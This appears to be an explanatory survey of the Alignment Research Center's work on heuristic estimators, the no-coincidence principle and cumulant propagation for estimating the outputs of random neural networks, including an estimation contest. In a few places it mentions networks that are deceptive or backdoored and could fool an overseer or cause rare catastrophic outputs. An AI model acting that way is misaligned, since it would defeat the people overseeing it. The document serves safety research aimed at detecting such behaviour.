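Christiano and colleagues left one attractive property off the list: a new argument should never make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and nothing else is known about them, so the estimate of A + B + C is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the correct proof has made the estimate less accurate. Someone who chooses which proofs to show can make the estimate much worse. If half of 100 such terms are positive, their sum is 0, but showing only the proofs for the positive terms gives an estimate of 50.

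An estimator therefore needs some protection against selected arguments. Christiano and colleagues propose testing this with cases where a large revision to the usual estimate would astonish mathematicians, such as the number of twin primes below 2^256. In each case, some formal version of the usual argument should keep the estimate near the usual answer even when an adversary supplies all the other arguments. They planned to keep a private set of such cases so that nobody could build the answers into an estimator.

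### Unpredictable errors

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the principle of unpredictable errors, which requires that an estimator be unable to predict the direction of its own errors. For example, if the arguments in Π imply that an estimate is too low, the estimate should have been higher.

Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the twenty whole numbers from 101 to 120. Before computing any of the digits, the best estimate of Y is 20 × 4.5 = 90. The digit for 101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5, and the digit for 102 is 4, which returns it to 90. After seeing the first digit, there is no reason to expect the second to move the estimate up rather than down.

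The simplest formal version is G(Y − G(Y | Π) | Π) = 0. In words, the estimated error of an estimate, given the arguments behind it, is zero. A more general property, iterated estimation, compares Π with a smaller set Π′ contained in it:

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

If Π′ contains only the digit for 101, the left side is the estimator's forecast of what it will return once it also has the digit for 102. Both sides should be 90.5. A companion property, error orthogonality, requires that estimates of other quantities from arguments in Π not help predict the error either.

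Both properties involve G's estimate of its own output, so they are easy to satisfy without improving anything. G could recognise an expression of the form G(Y | Π), compute G(Y | Π′) instead, and return that. The properties are also little help in designing G, because even the simplest equation they imply includes G's code.

The other approach, accuracy, replaces the outer G with a true average over a distribution D of quantities:

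E[(Y − G(Y | Π)) · X] = 0, with Y drawn from D

Here X is a predictor, a number that might carry information about Y. If X is always 1, the equation means the estimates are right on average. For other predictors, it means the error is uncorrelated with X, so adding a multiple of X to the estimate would not improve it. Suppose Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The estimate 3c₂ is right on average, but its error is 2c₁, so it is not accurate with respect to c₁. An estimator should ideally be accurate with respect to a rich collection of predictors and its own output.

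Linear regression would provide this if someone could compute the weights. The paper tests whether that is possible on two problems with very simple arguments. The first is to estimate the average product of n normal variables that have mean zero and known covariances. For four variables the answer is s₁₂s₃₄ + s₁₃s₂₄ + s₁₄s₂₃, where s₁₂ is the covariance of the first two. There is one term for each way of pairing the variables, so 20 variables give 654,729,075 terms. An argument can give the sum of a large, convenient group of terms. But finding the exact regression weights for just two such partial sums is at least as hard as 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. The weights depend on how many terms the partial sums share. Sampling can estimate this overlap, but the known methods may need exponentially many samples to get usable weights.

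The second problem concerns the permanent of a square matrix, which for a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad + bc. Different presumptions of independence give three estimates, which use only the row sums, only the column sums, and only the total of all entries. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the estimates are 10.5, 12 and 12.5, and the true permanent is 10. Multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by the total estimate gives 10.08. This is a natural way to combine the estimates when the entries are nonnegative, but it is not accurate in the required sense over any natural distribution of matrices.

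Regression over matrices with normally distributed entries gives a different rule. For 2 × 2 matrices, the estimate is 0.8 times the sum of the row and column estimates, minus 0.4 times the total estimate. For a matrix with a single 1 and three 0s, this gives −0.05, but a matrix without negative entries cannot have a negative permanent. An estimator should be able to correct this error once someone points it out, but the researchers knew of no natural way to make the correction while keeping the estimates accurate.

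They rejected accuracy because it rules out a sensible estimate and requires strange ones, even when there are only three short arguments to combine. How to formalise unpredictable errors remained an open question. ARC did most of this work in 2023, and during 2024 it turned to modelling the statistics of a network's activations directly.

### Surprise accounting

A definition of explanation also needs a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. The Alignment Research Center proposed surprise accounting, which adds the surprise in the explanation to the surprise that remains in the behaviour given the explanation. An event with probability p has log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads has 1 bit.

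ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs. The top half combines them in a tree of seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the connections. The bottom half combines the same inputs in another tree, and a final OR gate joins the halves. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits left in the behaviour | Total |
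|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates also follow a pattern | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs could have been TRUE or FALSE. It takes 1 bit to specify that the last gate is an OR rather than an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, which leaves 256 × log₂(4/3) bits.

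The next step is to compare the 15 connections in the top half with their counterparts in the bottom half. In each of the eight pairs at the inputs, exactly one connection has a NOT gate. In each of the seven later pairs, either both connections have one or neither does. Specifying this takes 15 more bits. If the AND and OR gates are still treated as random, the two values reaching the final gate have a correlation of −0.125, and the probability of TRUE rises to 0.78125.

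Finally, the bottom half has an OR gate wherever the top half has an AND gate, and vice versa. This pattern takes 7 bits to specify. The bottom half is therefore the negation of the top half, so one of them must be TRUE.

The pattern of NOT gates barely lowers the total by itself, but the last step depends on it. A search that required every step to lower the total substantially would stop at about 107 bits. ARC suggests comparing the total with the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour. It built this circuit by choosing the top half at random and copying it in negated form, so there is no reason to expect an explanation shorter than 23 bits. By the same standard, a lookup table is an adequate explanation of facts that a network has memorised, as long as no other explanation has a lower total.

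The counting is easy here because every choice has two options and there are only 256 inputs. A network with continuous inputs has no such number to multiply by. The total also depends on the estimator's defaults. If the estimator ignores all covariances, an argument has to list the ones that matter, whereas an estimator that tracks them all needs no list but takes longer to run. A complete account would therefore have to include running time in the total, and ARC's proposal does not specify how much it should count.

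### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced a rival test of explanations called causal scrubbing. A researcher states a hypothesis about which features of the input each part of a network responds to. A program then runs the network but replaces each part's activations with activations from a different input that matches the original on those features. Parts that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant get activations from a random input. If the network performs much worse, the hypothesis has left out something important.

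The method's default is much like the presumption of independence, because resampling destroys any relationship that the hypothesis does not mention. But its standard for an explanation is lower. For example, one hypothesis might be that the two halves of ARC's circuit always have opposite values. Scrubbing would run the top half on one input and the bottom half on another input that gives the top half the same value. The final gate would still output TRUE every time, so the hypothesis would pass without any account of why the halves are opposites. That account takes up 22 of the 23 bits in ARC's explanation.

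Causal scrubbing also needs a separate rule against hypotheses that are too detailed. Scrubbing under the hypothesis that every part of the network depends on the whole input changes nothing, so that hypothesis always passes, whereas surprise accounting would penalize the detail. Because the test uses sampled inputs, it will probably miss a mechanism that operates on one input in a billion. The advantage of causal scrubbing is that researchers can already run it on trained networks.

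### The no-coincidence principle

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to find explanations of neural networks, which requires that such explanations exist. It expects them to exist because of an idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* gives the example that if 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of 10%, a person should be able to point out something that makes this unsurprising, even if it is not a proof. ARC adds that the reason, written in a suitable formal language, should not be much longer than the statement of the fact. A trained network's low loss is a coincidence of this kind, because random weights would almost never achieve it.

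The principle does not cover every oddity. Hilton gives the example of possibilities that take 10 bits to specify and should each occur 1% of the time. There are 1,024 of them, so about ten should occur by chance, and those ten need not have a reason.

Some informal evidence supports the principle. Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's list of 105 unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warned against taking the figure too seriously because, without a formal standard, they could not check how easily they would have found equally convincing arguments for false statements.

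ARC's computational version replaces "outrageous coincidence" with a precise property of circuits. A reversible circuit C maps 3n bits to 3n bits and never sends two inputs to the same output. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and if C behaved like a random permutation, each would have one chance in 1,024 of producing such an output. The probability that none did would be about e^−1024, or 10^−445. The share of circuits with the property is larger than that, but those circuits, including the one that flips every bit, have it because of their structure.

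The conjecture is that there is an efficient verifier V, which reads a circuit and a string of advice π, such that:

- for every circuit with property P, some π of polynomial length makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π does.

Two earlier versions failed. In the first, the coincidence was that an ordinary circuit outputs 1 on every input. This isn't surprising, because many natural ways of choosing a random circuit mostly produce circuits with constant output, and a verifier could succeed by trying a few inputs without using the advice. The second version used circuits that never output a string of zeros. That prevents a verifier from succeeding by sampling inputs, but ordinary random circuits still do not behave like random functions, whereas reversible ones appear to.

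The 99% figure makes the conjecture much weaker than NP = coNP. With 100% instead, the two would be equivalent, and every circuit with the property would have a short proof of it. The verifier V is allowed to accept some circuits that lack the property, and it must. A circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest has about a 37% chance of having the property. V must accept all circuits of this kind that have it, and those that lack it have the same visible structure.

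*Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* uses a slightly weaker statement, which counts only random circuits that lack the property. It proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, this statement implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. Hilton is happy with either statement because he thinks almost all random circuits very likely lack the property. He would abandon the conjecture if they did not.

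According to the forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023 and bases its confidence in its whole agenda partly on it, though nobody there had worked on it directly for a while. If the conjecture proved false, ARC might stop believing that networks are explainable and change direction. A proof would be less informative than this suggests, because the advice that V accepts might not describe any structure, and even a helpful π might be too hard to find. ARC thinks that an uninformative proof of this kind is more likely than an equally uninformative disproof.

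In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) look for a version of the conjecture about neural networks. They first need random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, as they are for random reversible circuits. Using an approximation for very wide networks, they show that this happens only if the activation function, the fixed nonlinear function that each neuron applies, has an average of zero over a standard normal distribution.

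The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, does not meet the condition. Two uncorrelated inputs have a correlation of about 0.32 after one ReLU layer, and the correlation approaches 1 with more layers. Tanh meets the condition, and so does ReLU minus its average, 1/√(2π). With this shifted ReLU, each layer shrinks a small correlation by about 27%.

Dunbar and Aaronson's conjecture concerns tanh networks with n inputs, each +1 or −1, and n outputs. The coincidence is that no input makes every output negative. The rest has the same form as ARC's conjecture. They are agnostic about whether their own conjecture is true. They note as a limitation that the dependence between a network's outputs may become exponentially small only if the width is exponentially large, whereas it is already that small for reversible circuits of moderate size.

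The property that no input makes all n outputs negative also seems too common for the verifier to reject 99% of random networks. There are 2^n inputs, and each makes all n outputs negative with a probability of 2^−n, so on average one input does. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks will have no such input, and the verifier must accept all of these. If the property covered only half of the outputs, it would be rare, with a probability of about e^(−2^(n/2)).

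David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, finds the general principle dubious, though somewhat plausible. He and his colleagues could nearly always find a short heuristic argument for a famous theorem, but he was not convinced in two cases: the Basel problem (why 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … equals π²/6) and Jacobi's four-square theorem (a formula for how many ways a number can be written as a sum of four squares).

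Matolcsi was more worried about the Hadamard conjecture, which states that for every multiple of 4 there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected this to be true, but ARC could not find a simple argument for it. Matolcsi wrote in 2025 that ARC was in effect committed to the conjecture being false or having a simple explanation that everyone had missed, which he called an awkward foundation for an alignment agenda. This is hard to judge because "simple" has no agreed meaning without a formal language for heuristic arguments. He thought creating one would be a revolutionary achievement in mathematics, and that ARC had not got very far with it.

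### Estimators with a computing budget

By 2026, ARC had replaced the single estimator G(X | π) with a family of estimators, G_m(X | π), where m is the amount of computation allowed. ARC made this change because some facts about a network have no explanation but are easy to compute.

The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a circuit with 100 input bits, of which only the first ten affect the output. It outputs 1 on 49% of the 1,024 settings of those ten bits. There is a reason why the other 90 bits don't matter, but the figure is 49% rather than 50% purely by chance. With a single estimator, π would have to include the 49% as an unexplained fact. With a budget, π contains only the fact that ten bits matter, and the estimator checks the 1,024 settings. If it can check only 512, it treats the rest as evenly split between 0 and 1.

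In a 2026 reply to Matolcsi, Christiano said this was meant to fix a problem with ARC's earlier approach, which chose arguments to explain particular facts and so needed some way to decide which facts deserved space in the explanation. Now a single π is supposed to capture all the structure that a network acquires in training, while the estimator handles the endless unstructured details. A network with a trillion parameters should have one explanation, also of about a trillion parameters, that is good enough to answer typical questions about the network. A very specific question that takes n bits to state may need another n bits of advice.

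If the network is random, it has no structure to point out, so the explanation π can be empty. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* studies problems of this kind, which let researchers test G_m before anyone knows how to write an explanation.

A budget also gives researchers a standard for judging an estimate, which is what sampling would achieve in the same time. The explanation π could meet this standard by simply containing the answer, so ARC gives the network a second input, c, and scores the estimator on its average error over random values of c. If c has 100 bits, it has about 10^30 possible values, and an explanation about as long as the network's list of weights is too short to contain an answer for each one.

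The definition requires the estimator to be mechanistic, because otherwise sampling would qualify, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no precise definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is that an estimator may not generalise from tested inputs to untested ones. Michael Winer's 2026 account for ARC extends this rule to every part of the network. An estimator may choose at random which cases to examine, as long as it doesn't treat them as representative.

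ARC also doesn't know what language π should be in. Winer's best guess is some form of compression. A short program and a random seed completely determine AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without human games, but running that program means repeating the whole training. He suggests that an explanation might be a series of programs, each longer than the last and quicker to run. He calls these thoughts half-baked, which he attributes to ARC not fully understanding a single non-trivial problem in which structure has to be supplied as advice. He writes that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

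## Theorems and calculations on random networks

ARC has made the most progress on networks with random weights, for which an estimator needs no advice about structure. Its strongest positive result is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which calculates a random network's average output without running the network on any input. When the network is wide and has few layers, this method needs far less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy.

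### The matching sampling principle

If a network's output has variance V, the average of 1/ε² random runs has an expected squared error of ε²V, whatever goes on inside the network. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can always do as well in the same time. In the version that the Alignment Research Center stands behind, every architecture has an estimator G, and every setting θ of the weights has an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every ε:

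- G takes no longer than a constant multiple of the time needed for 1/ε² runs of the network.
- The squared error of G, averaged over random values of c, the second input that keeps π from simply containing the answer, is at most ε² times the average variance of the output.
- G is mechanistic.

For random networks, the weights themselves serve as c.

The principle is only that an estimator can match sampling, because some quantities have no further structure to exploit. For the circuit whose output depends on only ten input bits, an estimator that checks 512 of the 1,024 settings is typically off by 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for sampling 512 times. ARC hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

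A mechanistic estimator may not generalise to untested cases. Winer's account for the Alignment Research Center illustrates this with a problem about prime factors. A whole number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, like 6 = 2 × 3, and −1 if it has an odd number, like 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. The problem is to estimate the average score of the numbers up to 2^30, about a billion.

Suppose someone scores 1,000 of these numbers and gets a total of +40. Sampling assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones, so it divides the total by 1,000 and returns 0.04. A mechanistic estimator can start by presuming that the two scores are equally common and that one number's score carries no information about another's. Each unchecked number then contributes 0, so the estimator divides the same total by 2^30 and returns about 0.00000004.

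If the scores behave like coin flips, the true average is around 1/32,768 in size. Sampling 1,000 numbers typically gives an error of about 1/32, which is a thousand times larger than the mechanistic estimate's error. But if the assumptions are wrong, the mechanistic estimate may be very inaccurate, and checking another thousand numbers will hardly improve it. By the no-coincidence principle, there should then be a reason the assumptions fail, and someone could give the estimator that reason as advice.

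Winer applies the rule strictly. He would not let an estimator measure the correlation between two neurons on 100 samples, even samples drawn from a mechanistically calculated description of an earlier layer, because the danger in a deceptive network may lie in how its components work together.

### Cumulant propagation

Wu and colleagues study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) of width n. Each layer multiplies a list of n numbers by an n × n matrix of weights, and every layer but the last then applies an activation function, usually ReLU, to each result. Each weight is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and the inputs are n independent standard Gaussians.

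The task is to estimate each output's average over all inputs for one particular network. Most theory of wide random networks instead fixes the input and averages over the weights. Here, that would give zero for every output, regardless of which network is studied.

The method follows the distribution of inputs through the network, rather than individual inputs, and describes it with a list of cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. The user chooses a maximum order K, and the method ignores nearly all cumulants of higher order. At the input, every variance is 1 and all other cumulants are 0.

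Passing cumulants through a weight matrix W is simple because cumulants are multilinear, so each new cumulant is a weighted sum of old cumulants of the same order. The means μ become Wμ and the covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ. Third-order cumulants involve three neurons at a time, so updating them takes three copies of W. This step is exact, but updating all n^K cumulants of order K takes about n^(K+1) operations.

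Activation functions are harder because they are not linear. The method writes the function as a sum of Hermite polynomials: 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on. These are uncorrelated with one another when z is a standard Gaussian. For two neurons with jointly Gaussian values Z₁ and Z₂, Wright and colleagues gave this formula in 2024 for their covariance after an activation function φ:

Cov[φ(Z₁), φ(Z₂)] = a₁b₁C + a₂b₂C²/2! + a₃b₃C³/3! + …

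C is the covariance before the activation function. The coefficients a₁, a₂, … are the Hermite coefficients of φ for the first neuron, and the b's are those for the second. The a's and b's can differ because the neurons may have different means and variances. Wu and colleagues extend the formula to non-Gaussian distributions by adding terms for the higher cumulants.

Suppose two standard Gaussians with correlation 0.5 pass through ReLU. The first coefficient is ReLU's average slope, which is 1/2 because the slope is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. The second is the average of ReLU's second derivative, which is zero except at the corner. It equals the height of the Gaussian curve at 0, or 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. The first two terms are therefore:

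- 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1250
- 0.399 × 0.399 × 0.5² / 2 = 0.0199

They add up to 0.1449, and the exact covariance is 0.1453. The third term is zero, and the fourth accounts for almost all of the 0.0004 difference.

The next layer shows why width matters. Suppose one of its neurons subtracts the second ReLU output from the first. The difference has mean 0 and variance 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.145 = 0.391. If it were Gaussian, its average after another ReLU would be 0.249, which is 25% above the correct value of 0.199. The difference is far from Gaussian because it is exactly 0 whenever both original inputs are negative, which happens a third of the time. In a wide network, each neuron adds up hundreds of terms with random weights, so by the central limit theorem the sum is close to Gaussian, and a few low-order cumulants describe it well.

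### Neurons paired with themselves

The method described so far is not accurate enough, because truncating the formula is inaccurate when the same neuron appears twice. Truncation causes little error for two different neurons, because their covariance C in a wide random network of width n is usually around 1/√n, so the powers of C shrink quickly. At width 256, C is about 1/16, and keeping only the first term for ReLU makes the computed covariance about 2% too small. This error shrinks as the network gets wider.

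The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance, which does not shrink with width. With C = 1, the first term gives a variance of 0.25 after ReLU, which is 27% below the correct value of 0.341 at any width. Two terms give 0.330 and four give 0.336, so the estimate improves slowly as terms are added. The same problem affects higher-order cumulants in which a neuron appears more than once.

Wu and colleagues solve it with power cumulants, which are cumulants of powers of the activations. The variance of φ(Z) is the average of φ(Z)² minus the square of the average of φ(Z). Each average involves only one Gaussian variable, so a one-dimensional integral gives it exactly. For ReLU, the variance is 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341. At third order, the cumulant of X, X and Y equals Cov[X², Y] − 2E[X]Cov[X, Y], where each covariance is between different neurons. The method treats the square of the activation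 function as a second function with its own Hermite expansion.

When K is odd, the method also tracks one number from the next order up. For K = 1, this is the sum of the neurons' variances. Tracking only the means would leave out how widely each neuron's value varies, which affects the average after ReLU.

Wu and colleagues removed both of these corrections to check that they were necessary. Without them, the error no longer fell as the networks got wider, and the method was no longer competitive with sampling. Their error analysis had predicted this failure.

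### What the theorems guarantee

One run of the network takes about n² operations, so sampling needs time of order n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of order ε². Wu and colleagues prove that the basic version of cumulant propagation matches this. They also prove that a faster version takes time of order n/ε² if ε² is at most of order 1/n². The faster version stores the cumulants of order K in factored form, which takes about n^(K−1) numbers instead of n^K.

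For example, sampling needs about n³ runs, or n⁵ operations, to reach a squared error of around 1/n³. The faster version with K = 3 needs about n³ operations, a factor of n² fewer. The theorem guarantees only a factor of n because K must be a whole number, so an error slightly below 1/n³ requires K = 4 and about n⁴ operations.

Both theorems have further conditions:

- The number of layers stays fixed while the width grows.
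- The activation functions are polynomials. ReLU is not one, though Wu and colleagues believe that more work would extend the proof to it.
- The target error shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.
- The guarantee covers the average error over random weights, so the estimate can be bad for some individual networks.

The last condition is harmless if the network is drawn at random. But training searches for weights that behave unusually, and the theorems do not establish how badly the method might do on them.

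### Measurements at width 256

Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks with up to 12 hidden layers and widths from 4 to 256. They used five sets of random weights and compared each estimate with the average of about 17 billion runs.

At width 256, the faster versions of the method had a lower mean squared error than sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations, by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. Since sampling's squared error is inversely proportional to the number of runs, sampling would need about 1,000 times as many runs to match the method on the two-layer networks. Sampling with evenly spread inputs improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

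With eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling at K = 4. Its error grew roughly as the K-th power of the number of layers, L, and Wu and colleagues conjecture that it is at most a constant times (L/n)^K. Going from two layers to eight would then multiply the error at K = 4 by as much as 256, while sampling's error relative to the variance does not depend on depth. At any fixed depth, the method should again be more accurate than sampling if the network is wide enough. In narrow networks, however, a larger K can make the estimate worse. They believe that some sample-free method avoids this growth in error with depth, but they have not found one.

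The advantage was also generally smaller in running time than in arithmetic operations. The method still beat sampling in running time for networks with two hidden layers, but inefficient code for a fraction of the operations took up most of that time. The operation counts assume code that avoids repeated calculations on symmetric tables of cumulants, and the researchers had not written that code. These are problems of implementation, unlike the penalty for depth.

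Results were similar for two other activation functions, GELU and tanh. For these, the researchers calculated the one-dimensional integrals by evaluating each function at 100 chosen points. They concede that this is arguably not mechanistic, which shows that the term is still imprecise, even in ARC's own calculations.

### Rare events

To test low probability estimation, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in a four-layer network with a step function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The function's average output is then the probability that its input exceeds 3. They compared cumulant propagation at K = 3 with 5,695 random runs, which took a similar amount of computation.

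For events much rarer than one in 5,695, sampling usually finds none and returns zero. If it does find one, its estimate is far too high. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of less than 30% for probabilities 100 times lower, around one in 570,000. It remained the best method tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower, around one in 57 million. At the lowest probabilities, no method did much better than always answering zero.

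Other methods in the comparison sampled the distribution before the threshold and extrapolated to its tail. Fitting a Gaussian to the sampled mean and variance helped, and adding a sampled third cumulant helped more. The third cumulant measures skewness, which strongly affects how much probability lies far from the mean. Calculating the cumulants from the weights instead of sampling them worked best.

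In this test, the rare event is an extreme value of a nearly Gaussian quantity, so its probability follows from a few summary numbers. A backdoor can cause a rare event for reasons unrelated to those numbers. Estimating the probability of rare outputs is also harder for trained transformers, the networks behind language models.

### Training a network on the estimates

The estimates change smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can use them for training. ARC's plan for preventing catastrophes depends on such training, because ordinary training gives a network no signal to avoid an event that never occurs in its samples.

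Wu and colleagues tried this on a much simpler task, distillation, which means training a student network to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Both networks had four hidden layers and random starting weights, with a width of 16 for the teacher and 8 for the student. They treated the pair as one larger network receiving the same input twice, and used the means and covariances of the combined outputs to calculate the average squared difference between teacher and student.

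The student learned from these estimates, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training on batches of 36 random inputs, which took a similar amount of computation per step. Wu and colleagues suggest that the estimates may have become less accurate as training made the student's weights less random. Calculated estimates can also be wrong in the same direction at each step, whereas random sampling errors tend to cancel over many steps.

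### Random weights and Gaussian inputs

The distillation result points to the method's main gap, which is that it treats the weights as random even though the purpose of training is to make them non-random. Wu and colleagues suggest splitting trained weights into a structured part and a random part, which would require a way to turn learned structure into advice. They expect this to require access to the training process, and they expect that handling adversarially chosen weights will require access to the process that selected them.

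The inputs are also unrealistically simple. A Gaussian distribution has a known formula, so its cumulants are available from the start, but there is no such formula for the questions people send to a chatbot. Winer accepts that an estimator will have to learn about real inputs from samples, because reasoning about a network can't reveal how often people ask for help with homework. He considers this safe because nobody has optimised the data-generating process to fool an overseer, whereas training might produce a network that fools one.

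Even some kinds of random network remain unsolved. ARC expects recurrent networks to be much harder than MLPs. They apply the same weights at every step, which makes interesting structure far more likely to arise by chance. An estimator for random recurrent networks would have to handle this structure, so it might bring ARC much closer to the full matching sampling principle.

### Products of random functions

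Before it worked on MLPs, ARC solved a simpler geometric problem. Given k random directions in n-dimensional space, the problem is to find the probability that another random direction lies within 90 degrees of all of them. Each condition holds half the time, so the presumption of independence gives 2^−k. But the correct probability depends on the angles between the k directions. For two directions, it is 1/4 if they are at right angles and 1/3 if they are 60 degrees apart.

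To account for the angles, the Alignment Research Center writes each condition as a function that equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The product of these functions equals 1 only if all the conditions hold, so its average is the required probability. The method multiplies in one function at a time and replaces each result with the polynomial of limited degree that fits it best. It then takes the exact average of the last polynomial.

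For the two directions 60 degrees apart, allowing only constants gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25. Allowing polynomials of degree one gives 0.25 + 0.5/(2π) = 0.330, which is close to the correct 0.333. Higher degrees are more accurate but take longer, so the available compute determines the degree. Using Hermite polynomials made the calculation fast enough to be competitive with sampling.

ARC has since extended the approach to other averages of random products. One is the fraction of true-or-false assignments that satisfy a random logical formula, which requires every clause in a list to hold. Another is the permanent of a matrix whose entries are randomly +1 or −1, since a permanent can also be written as an average of products. For example, the permanent of the matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is the average of xy(ax + by)(cx + dy) when x and y are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1.

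These examples support the principle beyond neural networks, but as with the MLP result, their main limitation is that the functions must be random in a particular symmetrical way. In 2025, ARC had no general solution for directions drawn from an arbitrary Gaussian distribution, and it listed directions chosen by a learning algorithm as an open problem.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a platform for AI competitions, opened a public contest to improve on the MLP method. ARC acknowledged that its algorithms break down as networks get deeper, but was very confident that significant improvements were possible. Contestants submitted programs that take the weights of a random ReLU network and estimate the average value of each neuron in the last layer. Each program had a fixed budget of arithmetic operations, and its score combined accuracy with the share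 of the budget it used. Contestants could use language models to write their code. Any method was allowed, including sampling, though ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

The networks changed from round to round. If the error depends on L/n, as Wu and colleagues argue, the ratio in the last column largely determines how hard a round is for cumulant propagation.

| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Layers divided by width |
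|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 |

The results of Phase 1 did not match ARC's expectation. The best-performing methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, collects measurements that help explain why. The improvement from ARC's third-order code fell from a factor of 46 at depth 4 to 1.3 at depth 32. At depth 32, the fourth-order code ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes. Small errors in the estimated means passed from layer to layer without shrinking, so they accumulated.

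Some of the better published entries still used calculations from the weights to guide their sampling. One team used a quick Gaussian estimate of each neuron's distribution to find neurons that almost always output zero or almost always pass their input on unchanged, then concentrated its samples on the rest. Two other teams independently found the same set of 66,048 carefully spaced directions and used it in place of random inputs. The teams at the top of the leaderboard published nothing. Their squared errors were roughly a hundredth of the lowest in the survey, so the survey is a poor guide to the accuracy possible at depth 32.

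For Phase 2, AIcrowd made the networks wider and shallower so that methods like cumulant propagation would be more competitive. This gave them the same ratio of layers to width as the four-layer networks on which Wu and colleagues had beaten sampling. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026, and a participant on AIcrowd's forum said the winners would be announced on 15 November. The final ranking depends on running each team's chosen program on new networks, so the public leaderboard shows only interim results.

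On that leaderboard, a cumulant method did far better than sampling. *Everything we tried*, a September account by 504aldo, a one-person team then in about tenth place, put the advantage at a factor of about 200. ARC's faster third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the computing budget. 504aldo reorganised it and compressed the contributions from earlier layers, which reduced this to a quarter of the budget. The final version's mean squared error was 2.13 × 10^−8, compared with 3.93 × 10^−6 for ARC's covariance method, which needed much less computation.

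Departures from a Gaussian that arose in early layers still affected the output. When 504aldo kept only the contributions from the four most recent layers, the error rose to about 10^−6. Adding an approximation of part of the fourth cumulant halved the error with almost no extra computation. 504aldo found that this part was roughly proportional to the covariances, with a different constant for each layer, but could not explain why.

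504aldo estimated those constants from eight of the public networks and directed the language model Claude, which wrote all the code. ARC most wanted a different kind of progress. It offered separate prizes for algorithmic ideas, and wrote in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* that it was less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants or opaque code written by language models. In September, the leading entries were slightly more accurate than 504aldo's and used about 60% as much computation. 504aldo did not know how they worked, but suspected that they represented the cumulants in an entirely different way.

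## Experiments on small trained networks

Unlike a random network, a trained network has learned structure in its weights that its accuracy depends on. Small trained networks are therefore the easiest place to test whether anyone can find an explanation and use it to predict what a network does.

### Proofs about finding the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to use an understanding of a network to prove its accuracy. ARC funded the work, although it did not expect proofs to be practical for large networks. The researchers trained 151 single-layer transformers, each with about 8,300 weights, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

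The networks all solve the task in much the same way. A transformer's attention determines how much each input contributes to the output. In these networks, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and the network copies the number that gets the most. If the two largest inputs are 41 and 40, 41 gets about 77% of the attention the two receive. The order of the inputs hardly matters.

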